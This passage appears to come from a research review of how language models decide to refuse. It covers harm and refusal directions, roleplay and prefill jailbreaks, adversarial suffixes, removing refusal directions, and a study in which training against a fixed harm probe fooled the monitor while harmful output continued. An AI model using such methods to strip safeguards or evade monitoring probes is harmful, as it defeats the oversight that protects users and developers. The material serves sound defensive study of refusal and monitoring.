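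When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction during the reply, refusals returned in 93% of cases at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The intermediate layers evidently convert the harm signal into something else, and a signal added too late is not converted. This would explain how Sarvam's harm direction can cause refusal even though it is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction.

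### What information does refusal depend on?

A model can represent more about why a request is wrong than it uses to decide whether to refuse. When Kwon varied harm and alarming words independently, refusal depended mainly on harm, though alarming words also caused some refusals of harmless requests. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson asked whether refusal also depends on a model's wider moral assessment.

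The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B and 42 pairs of matched requests. Reblitz-Richardson found directions in the activations that distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text, then swapped only the part of the activations along the first $k$ of these directions between the two requests. Two readings at the decision token, the template token where the model turns to its reply, served as outcomes. One was the refusal reading, and the other tracked whether the model was about to approve or disapprove of something. The table gives the shift in each as a share of the shift from a full swap:

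| Moral directions swapped | Shift in moral judgement | Shift in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Swapping more moral directions kept increasing the shift in judgement, but the shift in refusal stopped growing after three. Swapping a single harm direction moved the refusal reading by 0.33, at least as much as swapping any number of moral directions did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow harm signal and does not depend on most of what the model uses to judge right and wrong. If so, a change of wording could weaken that signal and stop the refusal while leaving the model's moral judgement mostly intact, which would combine the weak-signal and separate-signals views.

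The evidence for this contrast is suggestive at best. In a related comparison of the two outcomes, the difference was 0.21, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling it would take about 140 pairs. However, the levelling-off recurred in a second set of 19 pairs. The harm direction alone explains only about a third of the full shift, so something else in the request must also affect the refusal reading.

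A shift in this reading at a single layer does not reliably indicate a change in whether the model refuses. Removing the refusal direction from one layer of OLMo raised its refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 62% to 78%, with 33 answers becoming refusals and 17 refusals becoming answers. A more thorough removal, applied through the model's weights, lowered the refusal rate on another set from 25% to zero.

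Reblitz-Richardson found no small group of heads that controls refusal in OLMo. The most influential head supplied 11.7% of the total refusal-specific push, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of what the model writes along the refusal direction at the decision token. This differs from Frank's description of a sparse circuit, but less than it first appears to, because Frank was looking for where refusal starts and he too had to disable heads in several layers before Phi stopped refusing.

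### Why low overlaps at the decision token mean little

OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but at the decision token they vary along only a few of them. One way to count these is the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If all the variance were spread evenly over ten directions, the ratio would be 10. Reblitz-Richardson measured 14.7 in OLMo, 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B. At the tokens of the text itself, the ratio was above 33 in the three models with a reported figure.

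Unrelated directions overlap a great deal by chance in a space this small. A random direction in about 15 dimensions has roughly $\sqrt{3/14.7} \approx 0.45$ of its length inside any three of them. In OLMo, the projections of real moral directions onto the moral subspace were 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. The test therefore can't distinguish real moral directions from random ones, so a low projection at this token doesn't show that moral information is absent.

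Researchers can still compare two directions extracted at the decision token, provided they use the right baseline. OLMo's refusal and moral-judgement directions had a cosine of 0.10 there, while random directions reached 0.41. In Llama 2, the cosine of 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions would be larger than expected by chance if the activations used all 4,096 dimensions equally, but it may well be chance if they vary along only ten or so.

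### Exceptions in other models

Llama-3.1-8B differed from OLMo. At layer 12, swapping the moral directions moved refusal by 0.85 and judgement by 0.79, while swapping the harm direction alone moved refusal by 0.59. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to draw on much of the model's moral assessment. Removing Llama's refusal direction also cut its accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions did not.

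Refusal also seems to become fixed earlier in Llama's network. Swapping in harmful content at layer 16 raised the refusal reading, but swapping it out there had no consistent effect. Swapping it out below layer 15 did lower the reading. An experiment that edited only layer 16 could therefore wrongly suggest that refusal doesn't depend on the harm signal.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the moral directions moved refusal by 0.54, while the harm direction alone moved it by 0.38, so refusal depends on something beyond the harm direction. Reblitz-Richardson had too few pairs (19) to tell whether refusal depends on as much beyond harm as moral judgement does.

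In GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence linking the harm direction to refusal is only correlational. During the model's reasoning, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. A passage inserted into its reasoning, arguing that a harmless request was dangerous, made the model refuse in all seven cases tested. A passage arguing that a harmful request was legitimate made it comply in six of ten cases (five of ten in a repeat). These reversals fit the third view, in which text written after the request overrides a refusal.

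The same paper qualifies an important piece of evidence for the first view. In Zhao's reply-inversion task, adding the harm direction flipped a third of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. An initial result in Llama-3.1-8B disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with a random direction of the same length as a control. In the repeat, the harm direction flipped none of Llama's answers and, if anything, pushed them towards "safe".

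### Requests inside a roleplay

Roleplay prompts directly test where the signal is lost, because they keep the harmful request visible and change only the text around it. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, put requests inside four fixed contexts, each with a role, a scenario and instructions for the answer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Refusal rates on harmful requests ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without the contexts and fell to at most 10.4% with them, averaged over the four contexts.

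They wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request and measured the average difference between the two in the activations. With $r$ as this difference for plain requests and $\delta$ as the difference inside a roleplay, the share that survives is

$$\rho = \frac{\delta\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means that the roleplay leaves the difference at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means that none of it remains along that direction. In the late layers of the three models that could be compared, the results were:

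| Outcome inside the roleplay | Share surviving at the request | Share surviving where the reply starts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal lost | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Refusal kept | – | 0.26–0.30 |

The separate-signals view predicts this pattern, in which the model still represents harm at the request but little of the difference remains where the reply begins. Chowdhury and colleagues call the pattern "safety-relay attenuation". However, most of the drop comes with the roleplay whether or not the model refuses. At the start of the reply, about 30% of the original difference remained when the model refused and about 10% when it complied, and the outcome is linked to this smaller gap.

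As with fine-tuning, the high values at the request don't rule out the wording view, because the request's words stay the same. The plain prompts to Llama and Qwen also included a short system message that the roleplay prompts lacked. That message is unlikely to be the cause, because Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either case.

Editing activations at the tokens that open the assistant's turn changes whether the model refuses. Chowdhury and colleagues added back the part of the harmful–harmless difference that the roleplay had removed. At the best settings, this restored refusal to 100% in groups of requests that the models had stopped refusing. When they instead removed the difference from plain requests, the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them. They computed the directions for these edits from the same requests they tested, so these figures are best-case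 results.

They looked for the components responsible in Llama, using new splits of the requests. Replacing the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with those from the same prompt without its scenario reduced harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points. The reverse swap raised them by only 20.5 points. For the prompt's instructions for the answer, the MLP in layer 10 had the most influence, and swapping its output cut harmful answers by 33.3 points. Random groups of heads had no comparable effect, so the results are specific to these components, as in Frank's work. But the experiments don't show that the components act by weakening the harm difference at the start of the reply.

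Some edits that restored refusals also made the models refuse harmless requests. When Chowdhury and colleagues steered activations to undo the average effect of the scenario, the refusal rate for the harmless counterparts rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. In Gemma especially, the edit seems to have made the model refuse almost anything in that context instead of helping it tell harmful requests from harmless ones again. An increase in refusals after an edit therefore does not by itself show that the model is again refusing requests because it recognises them as harmful.

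### Different kinds of harm

Treating harm as one direction may hide differences between types of harm, such as fraud and hate speech. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) computed a harm direction for each of 11 risk categories and removed the part it shares with a general harm direction, leaving a remainder perpendicular to general harm at that layer. They added this remainder to harmless requests in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then checked separately for statements that the request could cause harm and for refusals.

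Some of these remainders still made harmless requests seem harmful, especially those for hate speech and adult content. The order of the categories was nearly the same in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. Their effects on refusal were less consistent, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. The clearest mismatch was in Qwen:

| Category remainder added | Rise in answers that the request could cause harm | Harmless requests refused |
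|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 points | 1.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.1 points | 7.1% |

This favours the separate-signals view, because a large change in Qwen's stated judgements of harm hardly affected whether it refused. The two tests aren't quite equivalent, since Park and colleagues added the direction at different tokens in each and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. The mismatch is also an exception, because within each model, the categories that raised harm judgements more also usually caused more refusals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94.

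They also found that most of these remainders, when added, raised the general harm reading in later layers, although they have no general harm component at the layer where they are added. A low harm reading at one layer therefore doesn't rule out a high one later. This is another reason to be cautious about explanations that rely on the angle between two directions.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) tested whether harm directions are necessary. The paper is another version of the study whose probes reacted to harmless words such as "say". They trained 55 probes for specific kinds of harm on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes' directions nearly coincided, with a single dimension capturing 95% of their variation in almost every layer. They trained each probe to distinguish ten harmful questions from ten Alpaca instructions, so the directions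 may be similar partly because the probes learned the same difference between the two datasets.

When Shah and colleagues removed all of these directions at five layers, the share of safe replies to 100 harmful requests went from 89% to 91%. It should have fallen if refusal depended on the directions. On the wording view, this is because the probes had learned features that the model doesn't use to refuse. But new probes trained after the removal were still highly accurate, so the model could also have kept using harm information that the edit missed.

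### Producing harmful text

To comply with a harmful request, a model has to be able to write the answer as well as fail to refuse. Orgad, Wei and colleagues studied this ability in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They scored each weight $W$ by

$$I(W) = W\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is how improbable the model finds a harmful reply. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the reply less likely. They removed the weights with the most negative scores, except for those that matter for ordinary tasks.

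Removing between one weight in 200,000 and one in 100,000 sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models. Removing weights chosen for one category of harm also reduced other categories. For example, removing those chosen for malware reduced hate speech. These weights were more clearly separated from ordinary abilities in models with safety training than in their base versions. In OLMo-3, this separation became independent of refusal only after developers trained the model to prefer safe replies over unsafe ones.

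The altered models often returned to refusing even when an attacker had prefilled the opening of a harmful answer. This supports the third view, because Kwon attributed most of a prefill's effect to the model's tendency to continue text as it began. A model that is worse at continuing harmful text should break off and refuse more easily. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal as well, the models often produced incoherent text, so the loss of harmful answers wasn't just due to more refusals.

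The altered models also refused harmless requests more often, including ordinary questions about financial advice. Orgad and colleagues infer that some of the removed weights normally hold refusal back, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the return to refusal. Training the altered models on harmful examples largely restored their ability to give harmful answers, so they had kept much of the underlying knowledge. The removed weights are necessary for producing harmful answers but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights can't write at all. Refusal could be traced to a short run of neighbouring layers, whereas the ability to produce harmful text was spread more widely through the network.

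## Attempts to make recognised harm lead to refusal

Each of the four views suggests a different repair. If the link between recognising harm and refusing is broken, developers should strengthen it, and if the harm signal is weak, they should amplify it. If refusal fails during the reply, they should intervene at that stage, and if wording misleads the probes, they should retrain the probes on better examples. Trying these repairs also tests the views. But a drop in harmful answers is weak evidence by itself, because almost any training that makes a model refuse more will produce one. A repair supports the view behind it only if it does better than ordinary refusal training and doesn't also make the model refuse harmless requests.

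### Training harm and refusal together

HARC, the training method that Chua and colleagues built on their measurements of jailbreaks, is the most direct attempt to repair the link. For each harmful training request, it adds a penalty:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine between the activation at the request's last token and the harm direction, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the cosine between the activation at the template's last token and the refusal direction, and the margin $m$ is 0.5. A harmful request with cosines of 0.6 and 0.1, for example, would have a penalty of 0.4, all from the refusal term. For harmless requests the penalty is $\max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}})$, which pushes both cosines down to zero.

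HARC applies the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, using the reply's own harm and refusal directions. Chua and colleagues added these penalties because some attacks hide the harm signal while the model reads the prompt, and it appears only once the model starts to reply. One further term trains the model to produce refusal text, and another penalises changes to its replies to harmless prompts. Training shifts the directions, so HARC recomputes them every 200 steps.

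No term in the "coupling" loss contains both cosines. The loss rewards the model for raising each one on harmful examples, which the model could learn to do without making refusal depend on harm. However, the harm and refusal directions did become more closely aligned in the trained layers and later ones.

Chua and colleagues compared HARC with the unmodified model and five other methods: training on refusals, preference training (DPO), two methods that reshape the activations of harmful inputs (Circuit Breakers and RepBend), and CAST, which steers the model towards refusal as it runs. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of replies to four kinds of jailbreak, and the table gives the average rating, from 0 to 1. The harmless requests come from XSTest.

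| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: harmfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless requests refused | Qwen2.5-7B: harmfulness | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Training on refusals | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 16.5% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
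| CAST | 0.355 | 28.3% | 0.589 | 12.6% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

HARC doesn't have the lowest harmfulness score in either model, but the methods with lower scores refuse between 49% and 100% of the harmless requests. Only the plain refusal training used the same data as HARC, so the other comparisons partly reflect differences in training.

A better test of the separate-signals view compares the full HARC method with a version that drops the coupling penalties but keeps the refusal text and the protection for harmless replies. On three of the jailbreaks, Llama's harmfulness score fell from 0.492 to 0.233 without the penalties and to 0.120 with them. Qwen's score fell from 0.631 to 0.400 without them and to 0.173 with them. The further drop with the penalties is consistent with the view that raising the two readings together repairs refusal.

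The evidence for acting at both positions is weaker. In Llama, penalties on the prompt alone gave 0.120 and penalties on the reply alone gave 0.113, so using both was no better. In Qwen, penalties on the prompt alone did best, at 0.147. Using both gave the fewest refusals of harmless requests, but in Llama the difference from the prompt-only version was about one request in 250. These results give little support to the third view, which predicts a particular benefit from intervening during the reply. However, Chua and colleagues didn't test prefills, where that benefit should be largest. They also left persona framing out of these tests, although it was the jailbreak that most clearly combined a high harm reading with a low refusal reading.

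Code-obfuscated prompts improved least, from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama. The separate-signals view is consistent with this, because these prompts have almost no harm signal to connect to refusal. Chua and colleagues explain the result by saying that the training had almost nothing to strengthen. This seems wrong, because a cosine is most sensitive to small changes in an activation when the two vectors are perpendicular. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained no prompts from this attack. The model represents them much like harmless prompts, and HARC keeps both readings low on harmless prompts.

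In Llama-3.1-70B, HARC cut the harmfulness score from 0.618 to 0.064, but it lost its advantage on harmless requests. Refusals on a second set of harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 7.4%, and in Qwen2.5-72B they rose from 2.7% to 14.8%. Further training on only about 160 harmful examples returned the 8B model to its behaviour before HARC, whereas Circuit Breakers kept some of its effect until about 400. Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who know how HARC works.

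### Amplifying the heads that detect harm

If the harm signal is too weak, a developer could strengthen the parts of the model that carry it. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) did this by editing the weights of six chat models, without any training.

To find the heads that detect harm, they used 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as instructions for making a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items. They scored each attention head $h$ by

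$$D_h = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\Big(A_h(x_{\text{harmful}})_t - A_h(x_{\text{neutral}})_t\Big)\right]$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens that differ and $A_h(x)_t$ is the attention that the head pays to token $t$ from the last token of the input. A high score means that the head attends more to "bomb" than to "model".

To find refusal heads, they used the replies instead. They averaged the activations over each reply, subtracted the average for neutral prompts from the average for harmful ones, and picked the heads whose output during refusals pointed most strongly in the direction of this difference. They used the same calculation to pick out individual MLP neurons, which they call safety neurons.

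Swapping only the detection heads' output between the two prompts in a pair changed how strongly the refusal heads pushed towards refusal. In five models, putting the detection heads' output from the neutral prompt into the harmful run moved this push 20% to 35% of the way to its level in the neutral run. The reverse swap moved it 39% to 71% of the way to its level in the harmful run. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were only 0.7% and 18.2%.

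Chu and colleagues then doubled the output of the top 3% of detection and refusal heads, and in some models also multiplied the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. They optimised new adversarial suffixes against each edited model. The average share of replies that Llama Guard classified as safe rose from 43% to about 70%, though Llama Guard can also classify incoherent replies as safe.

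Doubling the detection heads alone increased safe replies against the original suffixes in all six models, as the weak-signal view predicts, though in one model the increase was only from 6% to 8%. In Llama-3-8B, safe replies rose from 72% to 97%, but the detection heads barely influenced the refusal heads in that model, so the edit probably worked by some other route there. The improvement in behaviour therefore doesn't confirm the proposed path from detection to refusal.

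The edits also made five of the six models refuse more harmless requests that sound harmful. The average refusal rate on these requests rose from 34% to 41%, and Mistral's rose most, from 32% to 48%. Chu and colleagues call these changes marginal, but the increase suggests that part of the gain came from a general shift towards refusing. The way they chose the heads may contribute, because a head that responds to the word "bomb" could be detecting alarming vocabulary. Doubling its output would then do little to make models refuse Karne's indirect requests, which often contain no such word.

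### Letting a detector trigger the refusal

A developer can also leave the faulty link alone and let a probe decide when the model should refuse. Bosco and Srinivasan tested this detect-then-gate design in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, mainly on Falcon-Mamba. A linear probe scores the prompt once. If the score passes a threshold, the system adds a refusal direction to the model's activations at every token of the reply:

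$$y_t' = y_t + \alpha\,\hat{u}$$

Here $y_t$ is what a layer is about to add to the residual stream, $\hat{u}$ is the refusal direction computed at that point, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The probe's direction detects harm well but doesn't cause refusal when added, so the design needs separate directions for detecting harm and causing refusal.

The gate cut the success rate of attacks on Falcon-Mamba from 98% to 5% for prefix injection, in which the prompt pushes the model to start its reply agreeably. The rate fell from 87% to 16.5% for fictional framing and from 81.5% to 30% for persona roleplay. When Bosco and Srinivasan added the direction on every prompt, without using the probe, attacks succeeded as often as with the gate, but the model refused 86% of harmless requests that sound harmful. With the gate, it refused 12%, the same as the unmodified model. This test is lenient because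 they had trained the probe to let such requests through.

The direction adds no protection of its own, since a system that returns a fixed refusal message whenever the same probe fires does just as well. Bosco and Srinivasan present the gate as a test of where refusal can be read rather than as a better defence. The probe flagged nearly all of the prefix-injection prompts, although the model almost always answered them. This supports the claim that the model contains an unused harm signal, which would have looked doubtful if the probe had missed those prompts.

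However, the gate's success doesn't show why the signal went unused. The gate supplies a refusal from outside the model, which could work whether the model's own refusal was never triggered or was lost during the reply. Bosco and Srinivasan also trained the probe on requests inside jailbreak templates, so it may have learned to find harm that the model's own refusal mechanism can't detect.

Probes trained only on plain requests flagged every harmless request inside a jailbreak template in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the hybrid model Zamba2. Adding such requests to the training data fixed this, except at one of the two sites tested in Zamba2. The probe can also miss harmful requests. In RWKV-6, a model without attention, it flagged all of the harmful requests when they were plain but none when a well-known persona prompt surrounded them. Attackers can also target the probe. In one test, optimising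 a suffix against the whole system raised the attack success rate from 3.7% to 15.3%.

### Activation probes in deployed systems

Google uses probes to detect misuse of user-facing versions of Gemini, drawing on findings from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested probes on requests related to cyberattacks and found that existing designs failed when moved from short inputs to long ones. New designs handled long inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle multi-turn conversations and testers who adapted their attacks.

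The failure on long inputs is a problem for any defence that relies on the model's own harm signal, because a probe that finds the signal in a one-sentence request may miss it in a long document.

Kramár and colleagues got the best results relative to compute by pairing a probe, which needs little compute, with a language model prompted to act as a classifier. This is compatible with Karne's finding that pairs of detectors rarely beat the best single one, because a pair can use less compute than the language model alone without catching requests that the language model misses. Karne held every pair to the same false alarm rate and tested whether it caught the requests that Gemma would answer, while Kramár and colleagues wanted accuracy with little compute.

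Anthropic wants such monitors for a different reason. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that they have become more urgent because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey wants monitors that look for misbehaviour by the model itself as well as harmful requests from users. They will need the same evidence that a reading reflects what the model represents and not just the words in its context.

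### Retraining a detector to ignore wording

If a detector reacts to wording, training data that separates wording from harm should fix the problem. Karne tried this on Qwen3Guard, the text classifier from the steering experiment. Karne trained it on indirect, direct and blunt versions of 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma had answered 105 of the test requests when they were worded indirectly. After each round of training, Karne reset the classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

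| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with alarming words flagged | Average caught on 24 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests as originally worded | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
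| The same, plus harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |

When only the harmful requests were reworded, the classifier caught nearly all of the answered requests, but it also flagged harmless prompts because it had partly learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Rewording the harmless prompts in the same three ways removed most of these false alarms and kept most of the gain. This comparison tests the wording view, because separating wording from harm would not have helped if the classifier could catch indirect requests only by flagging all indirect wording.

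The classifier now also flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. The usual remedy is to add "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 of them from OR-Bench, but they barely reduced these false alarms and wiped out the improvement on other benchmarks. The share of persuasive requests caught, which had risen from 8% to 36%, fell to 3.5%. When Karne added the hard negatives to the harmful requests in their original wording, the classifier caught only 3.5% of the answered indirect requests and none of the persuasive ones.

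Karne attributes this to the style of the OR-Bench prompts, which are indirect requests on sensitive topics and are all labelled safe. The classifier learned to treat that style as a sign of safety, and persuasive attacks use much the same style. A classifier can learn this kind of shortcut from any style that appears under only one label.

The last version avoided this by adding 450 harmless requests with alarming words, again in three wordings, and penalising changes to the classifier's original scores on harmless text. It flagged 4.8% of harmless prompts with alarming words and still caught 88% of the answered indirect requests. But it caught only 23% of persuasive requests, so developers have to choose between missing more of these and flagging more harmless prompts.

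The gains on the test requests may be large partly because the same instructions produced the training and test versions. The smaller improvement on other benchmarks, from 44% to 55%, is a more reliable guide to how the method would perform elsewhere. The result still matters for the weak-signal view, because it shows that a detector can learn to catch many indirect requests from their text alone, so a low harm score isn't inevitable. Retraining also reduced the classifier's difference in harm reading between the indirect requests that Gemma refused and those it answered, from 0.72 to 0.12 standard deviations. Karne retrained text classifiers but not activation probes, so it is unknown whether similar training would raise the harm reading inside Gemma or make Gemma refuse.

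### Does training against a probe spoil it as a monitor?

Developers could also use a harm probe to train the model itself, rewarding it for replies that the probe scores as harmless. The worry is that the model will learn to fool the probe and continue to produce harm. Researchers in Zurich and Tübingen tested this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They started with a version of Llama-3-8B from which someone had removed refusal, and with Mistral-7B, which never had much. At each step the model wrote replies, and training adjusted the model to reduce

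$$L_{\text{probe}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max\big(0,\, 1 + z(h_t)\big)$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens in the replies and $z(h_t)$ is the probe's score for the activation at token $t$, with positive scores meaning harm. The loss reaches zero when every token scores −1 or lower. A second term kept the model's ordinary replies close to the original ones.

When the researchers left the probe unchanged, training moved the model's activations to the harmless side of the probe's boundary without much change in what the model wrote. The loss fell to zero, but the replies still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers updated the probe after every step, harmful replies became much less common, and the versions they selected kept at least 95% of the original model's performance on general tests.

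The sceptical view would predict the first result, in which a harm reading fell while the harm stayed. If the updated probes had failed in the same way, that would have been strong evidence that such readings have little to do with how a model produces harmful text. Their success suggests that the two are connected, but that a probe fitted once doesn't track the connection as the model changes.

The training did not teach the models to refuse. At most 1% of their replies to harmful requests were explicit refusals. The Llama model's reply to a request for a bomb-making tutorial described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other replies, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The method therefore makes the models' replies less harmful but does not make them refuse when they recognise harm. One advantage is that an attacker gains little by removing the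 refusal direction. Removing it changed the trained models' harmfulness scores by between −0.03 and +0.07, but raised the ordinary Llama-3-8B's score from 0.09 to 0.76.

The researchers fitted new probes to the trained models to see whether harm was still detectable. The new probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. The harmful and harmless examples came from the same dataset, so the probes couldn't rely on differences between sources.

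But those examples were existing replies from the dataset, not replies that the trained models had written. The result shows that the models still distinguish harmful text when they process it, but not that a probe would catch the harmful replies a model still writes after being trained to keep its probe scores low. Those are the replies a monitor most needs to catch. The jailbreaks in the study also weren't designed to evade the probes. A developer who trains against a probe would at least need to fit a new one afterwards and test it on harmful replies that the trained model still writes.
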